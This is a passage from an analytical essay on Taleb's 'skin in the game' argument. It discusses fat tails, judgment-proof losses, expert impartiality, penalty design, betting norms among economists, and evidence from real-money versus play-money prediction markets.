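Their mathematical argument is that the chance of a large loss differs from its expected cost. Let P be the chance that a loss exceeds some threshold K. Someone who multiplies K by P has left out how far beyond K the loss may go. For a common family of fat-tailed distributions, their formula for the expected cost of such losses reduces to

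K × P × α/(α − 1),

where a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 3, the expected cost is 1.5 times K × P. If α is 1.1, it is 11 times as large, and if α is 1 or less, it is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for both pandemics and wars. A forecaster could therefore estimate P correctly for years and still know almost nothing about the expected damage.

The same argument weakens survival as evidence of good judgement, because whether a trader is still in business is also a yes-or-no fact. Twenty years without bankruptcy suggest that ruin is infrequent, but do not show how large the loss would be if it came. Some survivors will also have been lucky. If 10,000 people with no skill made an even bet every year and left after their first loss, about ten would still have perfect records after ten years.

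Taleb's own strategy is less open to this suspicion than most. A trader who buys protection against crashes usually accepts frequent small losses in return for an occasional large gain, so a short record may make him look worse than he is, whereas it makes a fund with hidden risks look better. Taleb is also not obviously breaking his own rule, because the rule in the 2014 paper is that forecasters should disclose their portfolios, which are different from past returns. Still, a footnote about qualified investors does not let the public check his portfolio or his returns.

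Taleb and colleagues make a weaker argument in their reply when they ask of Tetlock's forecasters, "why aren't they so rich?" They say they would have preferred not to raise this and do so only because of the challenge. But if making money is poor evidence that a trader understands risk, the forecasters' lack of wealth is also poor evidence that they don't.

### Losses nobody can repay

Exposure is also limited, because people can lose only what they have. A company with $1 million in assets might run a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $100 million. The expected harm to others is $1 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10,000. It would refuse to spend $50,000 a year on a device that prevented the accident, although the benefit to others would be twenty times the cost. A heavier fine would change nothing, because the company could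 not pay it and would be what lawyers call judgment-proof.

The essayist Ian Welsh argues in *Is “Skin in the Game” Good?* that the people most responsible for the financial crisis caused losses far beyond anything they owned, and that even life imprisonment or death would only come close to matching those losses. Other harms appear only after the people who caused them have died. Welsh calls counting on this a "death bet", and he says that adults in the late 1970s made this bet about climate change and won. He adds that before 2008, people making a bad deal would say "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

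Welsh also argues that a threat works only if it is almost certain to be carried out, because criminologists have found that likely capture deters people more than harsh sentences. He gives no evidence that this holds for bankers or officials. If it does hold for them, exposure will be the weakest deterrent against rare disasters, where Taleb thinks it matters most, because a once-in-a-century disaster is very unlikely to happen while the person responsible is still in charge.

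Taleb and Sandis ask only for a penalty that deters, and prison or disgrace can deter a person whose money would not cover the harm. This partly answers the objection about wealth, but not the problem of harms that appear after the person has died. For dangers to a whole system, Taleb and Sandis also rely on restricting who may decide and how much damage an error can do.

Those measures may well be wise, but a limit on a bank's size protects the public even if the banker has nothing to lose. If such limits work, skin in the game is not strictly necessary. Taleb could reply that an official has to enforce the limit, and that one who loses nothing when a bank fails may let it grow too large.

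## Can a society of specialists follow the rule?

Most people depend on specialists whose work they cannot check, such as the radiologist who reads a scan, the engineer who certifies a bridge, the judge, and the scholar whose findings enter a textbook. These specialists rarely share in the consequences of their judgments. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour, for example, does not suffer the patient's illness. In some jobs the separation is deliberate. A judge earns the same salary whichever side wins, and a meat inspector should not own the slaughterhouse. Taleb's advice to ignore people who have nothing to lose therefore seems to exclude some of the advisers people have most reason to hear.

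Philosophers discussed this dependence long before the book. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that deferring to experts is often the rational choice, because people who tried to work everything out for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman listed evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, credentials, track records, and signs of interest or bias. Goldman thus treats an expert's stake in the question as a reason for suspicion, not for trust as Taleb does.

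### Stakes and impartiality

Zoe Williams raises this conflict in her Guardian review with the example of a murdered child's mother writing the law on homicide. The mother would have more at stake in that law than almost anyone, but would also find it harder than almost anyone to be fair to a defendant.

On the 2014 definition, the mother does not have skin in the game. She has suffered from someone else's act, and if her law were too harsh, the harm would fall on innocent defendants. But Taleb does not always use that definition. In a public conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen (Conversations with Tyler, *Nassim Nicholas Taleb on Self-Education and Doing the Math*, 2018), he explained why he had been sure that Donald Trump would win. Trump had reportedly lost more than a billion dollars of his own money, and Taleb compared such a loss to a scar that proves a person is real. Williams's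 example is a good objection to treating scars as a qualification.

Welsh claims more broadly that the best analysts generally have no stake, because detachment lets them see things as they are. He applies this to doctors too, arguing that surgeons paid per operation will operate more, whether or not the patient needs it, while a doctor on a flat fee has no reason not to do what is best. Welsh offers no data, and his surgeons have a stake only in the gains, which Taleb would also condemn. But the threat of losses can distort decisions too, as in defensive medicine.

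Courts have long had a rule that no one may judge his own case. In 1927 the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the village mayor who tried the defendant received a $12 fee only if he convicted. The fee gave the mayor a stake in one verdict, and he faced no penalty for convicting an innocent man. A penalty for error differs from such a fee because it applies whichever side the judge wrongly favours. In L. W. King's translation, the fifth law of Hammurabi's code removed a judge from the bench if his own fault had led to a wrong decision, and made him pay twelve times the fine he had set. Later translators read it as a law against changing a verdict after sealing it.

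In practice, a penalty for error can easily turn into a stake in one answer. Suppose an inspector must decide whether to close a building that may be unsafe. Let p be the chance that it is unsafe, L what he loses if he leaves an unsafe building open, and C what he loses if he closes a safe one. Closing costs him (1 − p) × C on average and leaving it open costs him p × L, so he does better to close the building if

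p > C/(C + L).

If a collapse and an unnecessary closure would each cost the inspector 100, he closes any building that is more likely than not to be unsafe. If he also earns a fee of 60 for every closure, the threshold falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. Even without a fee, it falls to 10 per cent if a collapse costs him 90 and an unnecessary closure costs him 10. That much caution may be right, since a collapse can kill people. But the relative size of the two penalties usually depends on which mistakes the public notices, when it should depend on how much each mistake harms the public.

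Forecasters are easier to treat fairly, because events show who was right. When the forecaster Nate Silver offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election, the New York Times's public editor objected that betting was inappropriate for a journalist. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choose the side at random, and hide the bet from him until after the election. Silver would then have no reason to prefer either candidate.

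This design removes the bias, but it rewards accuracy less than Tabarrok suggests. Suppose a contract pays $1,000 if Obama wins, and his true chance is 75 per cent. If Silver publishes 90 per cent, the buyer pays $900 for a contract worth $750 on average, so the buyer loses an average of $150 and the seller gains it. Because chance decides which side Silver takes, his average result is zero whatever he publishes. The bad forecast only makes his result slightly more variable, raising its standard deviation from about $433 to $458. If a critic chose the side instead, Silver would lose $150 on average.

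A scoring rule can do the same job without an opponent. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe a free football contest that awards 100 − 400 × q² points, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the losing team. A contestant who thinks a team has a 75 per cent chance expects 25 points for reporting 75 per cent and 16 for reporting 90, so he does better to report his honest estimate, whichever team he supports.

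Courts cannot score judges this way, because later events rarely show whether a verdict was right. They rely on appeals and published reasons, which put a judge's reputation at risk. Since Taleb and Sandis count a risk to reputation as exposure, an impartial judge can satisfy their rule. Such a judge is harder to reconcile with the book's stricter claim that people who take no risks should make no decisions.

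### How much exposure is enough?

Chris Edwards asks in Skeptic how much skin a powerful person should have in the game. He asks whether a high school football coach who puts young men's brains at risk should suffer blows to the head himself, or whether losing the game is enough. He also asks whether surgeons should stand ready to suffer what their patients suffer, and whether Lincoln should have taken up a rifle at Gettysburg.

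Taleb and Sandis had already answered part of this by asking only for a penalty "costly enough to be a disincentive", which can be lost patients for a surgeon or a lost election for Lincoln. But the example of the coach shows that the penalty must at least be tied to the right harm. A coach suffers when his team loses, and fear of losing gives him a reason to send a concussed player back onto the field.

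The answer also leaves open who should bear the risk. Taleb and Sandis endorse Ralph Nader's proposal that politicians who vote for a war should subject themselves or their relatives to the draft. Lincoln's eldest son spent most of the Civil War at Harvard and joined General Grant's staff only in 1865. Conscripting him earlier might have made his father more careful, but it would be hard to reconcile with the fairness claim, because the son had not decided anything.

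It is also hard to calculate what penalty would be "costly enough". Suppose a financial adviser earns an extra $200,000 by recommending a risky product, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the product fails and somebody traces the failure to her. If she compares the gain with the average penalty she can expect, only a penalty above $10 million would outweigh it. Few advisers could pay that, and honest ones might leave the profession rather than risk it.

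The right amount also depends on the purpose. A fine of $10,000 may deter an adviser from chasing a $5,000 commission if she is sure to be caught, but it does little for a client who has lost $500,000, so it does not satisfy the fairness claim. Filtering requires the adviser to leave the profession, and a rich adviser can pay the fine and carry on. Taleb and Sandis's answer therefore sets a standard for deterrence but leaves open how much fairness or filtering would require.

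Welsh would rather have powerful people live with the results of their decisions alongside everyone else, without private schools, private jets or health care that poor people cannot buy. Nobody would then need to calculate a penalty for running the schools badly. But this would require drastic control over how people spend their money, and it would not help with surgeons, since no law can make a surgeon share a patient's illness.

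### Scholars, forecasters and the betting debate

Taleb is especially demanding of people who deal in ideas. Taleb and Sandis complain that economists face no penalty for a wrong model as long as it pleases journal editors, and that no mechanism removes them when their models cause harm. They would therefore stop economists from teaching practitioners. Taleb developed the idea in a discussion with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Conversations with Tyler, where he half-jokingly recommended running something like a casino for seven or eight years before studying economics. He would exempt poetry and pure mathematics, provided people study them for their own sake.

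Taleb's preference for practitioners makes sense in plumbing, where a leak quickly exposes a mistake. Bankers get much less feedback about crashes. Richard Fuld and James Cayne had spent long careers in banking and had fortunes at stake, but neither foresaw the 2008 crash. An outsider with no position to defend may also find it easier to point out that a whole profession is wrong.

Taleb and Sandis want the public to judge forecasters only by their portfolios or by what they have committed to doing. They argue that people take more risk after seeing a numerical prediction, so a forecaster who loses nothing draws others into danger. Taleb told Cowen in Conversations with Tyler that nobody should be a public intellectual if their statements carry no risk.

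Economists were arguing about a similar demand nine years before *Skin in the Game*, though their debate is not about the book. Caplan believes that scholars should be ashamed if they refuse to bet publicly on their views. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It, first published on Econlib in 2009), he reports Cowen's fear that this would become "a tax upon ideas". When Taleb and Caplan shared a stage in 2018, they talked about education.

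Caplan replied that betting taxes false ideas. He granted that it also taxes thinking out loud, but only for people who refuse to back down after constructive criticism. That is too optimistic if willingness to bet becomes the test of seriousness. Eli Dourado's *Some points on betting* argues that a betting norm probably pushes people towards conventional views, because nobody will ask them to bet on those. Scholars might then never hear some unconventional claims that are true.

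Cowen also asked how scholars would feel about having to reveal their investments, since those are their "real bets". This is close to Taleb's demand, and Caplan's answer is the best argument against it. An investor who holds an index fund is betting on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and much else at once, but only as they affect share prices. In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan adds that nobody can work out what a stranger believes from their portfolio. On Econlib (2021) he gives the example of someone who expects unemployment to fall to 4 per cent. That person may have no reason to buy shares, because prices may already reflect the same expectation.

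Caplan accepts that people who give investment advice should reveal what they own. Taleb's rule is therefore reasonable for a stock-picker, but a portfolio is almost no help in judging whether a historian, an epidemiologist or a critic of the Libyan war is right.

Caplan goes too far in the other direction when he says that people who refuse all bets know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. Scott Sumner, another economist, explained in a December 2024 Econlib post why he does not bet. Before that year's presidential election, he gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of winning, while he recalls the betting markets giving 60 to 65 per cent. He estimates that a $10,000 bet at 62.5 per cent would have earned him $2,000 on average. He turned this down because small winnings would not change his life, a large bet would put his wife's money at risk, and he dislikes the paperwork.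 Trump won, so Sumner's refusal to bet did not mean he was wrong.

Sumner also objects that forecasting is the wrong test of an economist. He does not think he can predict big swings in national spending, but he believes he knows how a central bank could prevent them. A bet on next year's figures would not test that belief.

Cowen argues more generally that science, journalism and business innovation have mostly succeeded without small personal bets, relying instead on other stakes that people have in their ideas. Robin Hanson, also an economist, quotes this argument in Overcoming Bias' *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* and takes it as an admission that existing institutions tolerate a lot of hypocrisy. Both may be right. Reputation is a real stake for a scientist, but Taleb thinks academics earn their reputations by pleasing one another.

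### Real money and play money

Prediction markets offer a direct test of whether forecasters need to risk money, because some use real money and others use points. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 out of 100 implies a probability of about 70 per cent.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared real-money and play-money prediction markets on 208 American football games in 2003. They took the last price before noon on the day of each game from TradeSports, where people bet their own money, and NewsFutures, where new players received free play money. They measured each market's error as the average probability its prices implied for the losing team.

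| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average error | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Rank after 14 weeks in a contest with 1,947 people | 12th | 11th |

The difference in average error was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.016, so the study found no advantage for either market but could have missed a small one. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but it also gives the most influence to people who are rich for other reasons, whereas traders on NewsFutures could become rich only by forecasting well.

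NewsFutures players still had something to gain, since the richest could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars and everyone could boast. Football is also an easy case, because newspapers and bookmakers have already done much of the research. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had a stake in the result. In a later comment, reprinted by Econlib (2017), he argued that very little data supports the belief that real-money markets do better.

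Other evidence is less favourable to play money. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, studied 44,169 trading observations on iPredict, a site that offered both real-money and play-money contracts. Play money looked slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not significant, and the two kinds of contract did not all cover the same events. On the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. Money may therefore matter more where information is harder to find than it is in football.

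Larger stakes may help too, although the evidence from the 2024 American election conflicts. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored daily forecasts of the presidential race by squared error, so lower scores are better. Four markets without a tight limit on bets scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Crane and Strumpf credit financial incentives. But all these scores concern one event. A forecaster who gave Trump a 50 per cent chance every day would have scored 0.25, and one who always said 59 per cent would have scored about 0.17.

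Their data on individual traders, which the exchange Kalshi supplied, are more informative. People who traded only once put 73 per cent of their money on Kamala Harris. For people who made more than 100 trades, the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their neighbourhood. This fits the idea that traders with more at stake set their preferences aside, but the frequent traders may already have been better forecasters.

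Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 contracts from the last five weeks of the same campaign and found the opposite ranking. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93 per cent of markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78 per cent on Kalshi and 67 per cent on Polymarket, another large exchange. The exchanges did not all offer the same contracts, which may explain part of the gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that bigger stakes produce better forecasts.

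*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows what can go wrong when one person holds most of the information. On Manifold, a play-money site, users can open markets on their own goals, such as going to the gym three times a week. Prices overstated the chance of success by 4.4 percentage points for personal goals, compared with 0.9 points for outside events. Other traders did little to correct the prices on personal goals. The people who set the goals supplied 38 per cent of the eventual movement towards the right answer, compared with 9 per cent for creators of markets on outside events.

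A rule that made these people bet on their own goals might reveal what they know. But it would also give them a stake in an outcome that they control and usually report themselves. Someone who bet that he wouldn't go to the gym could win by staying at home.
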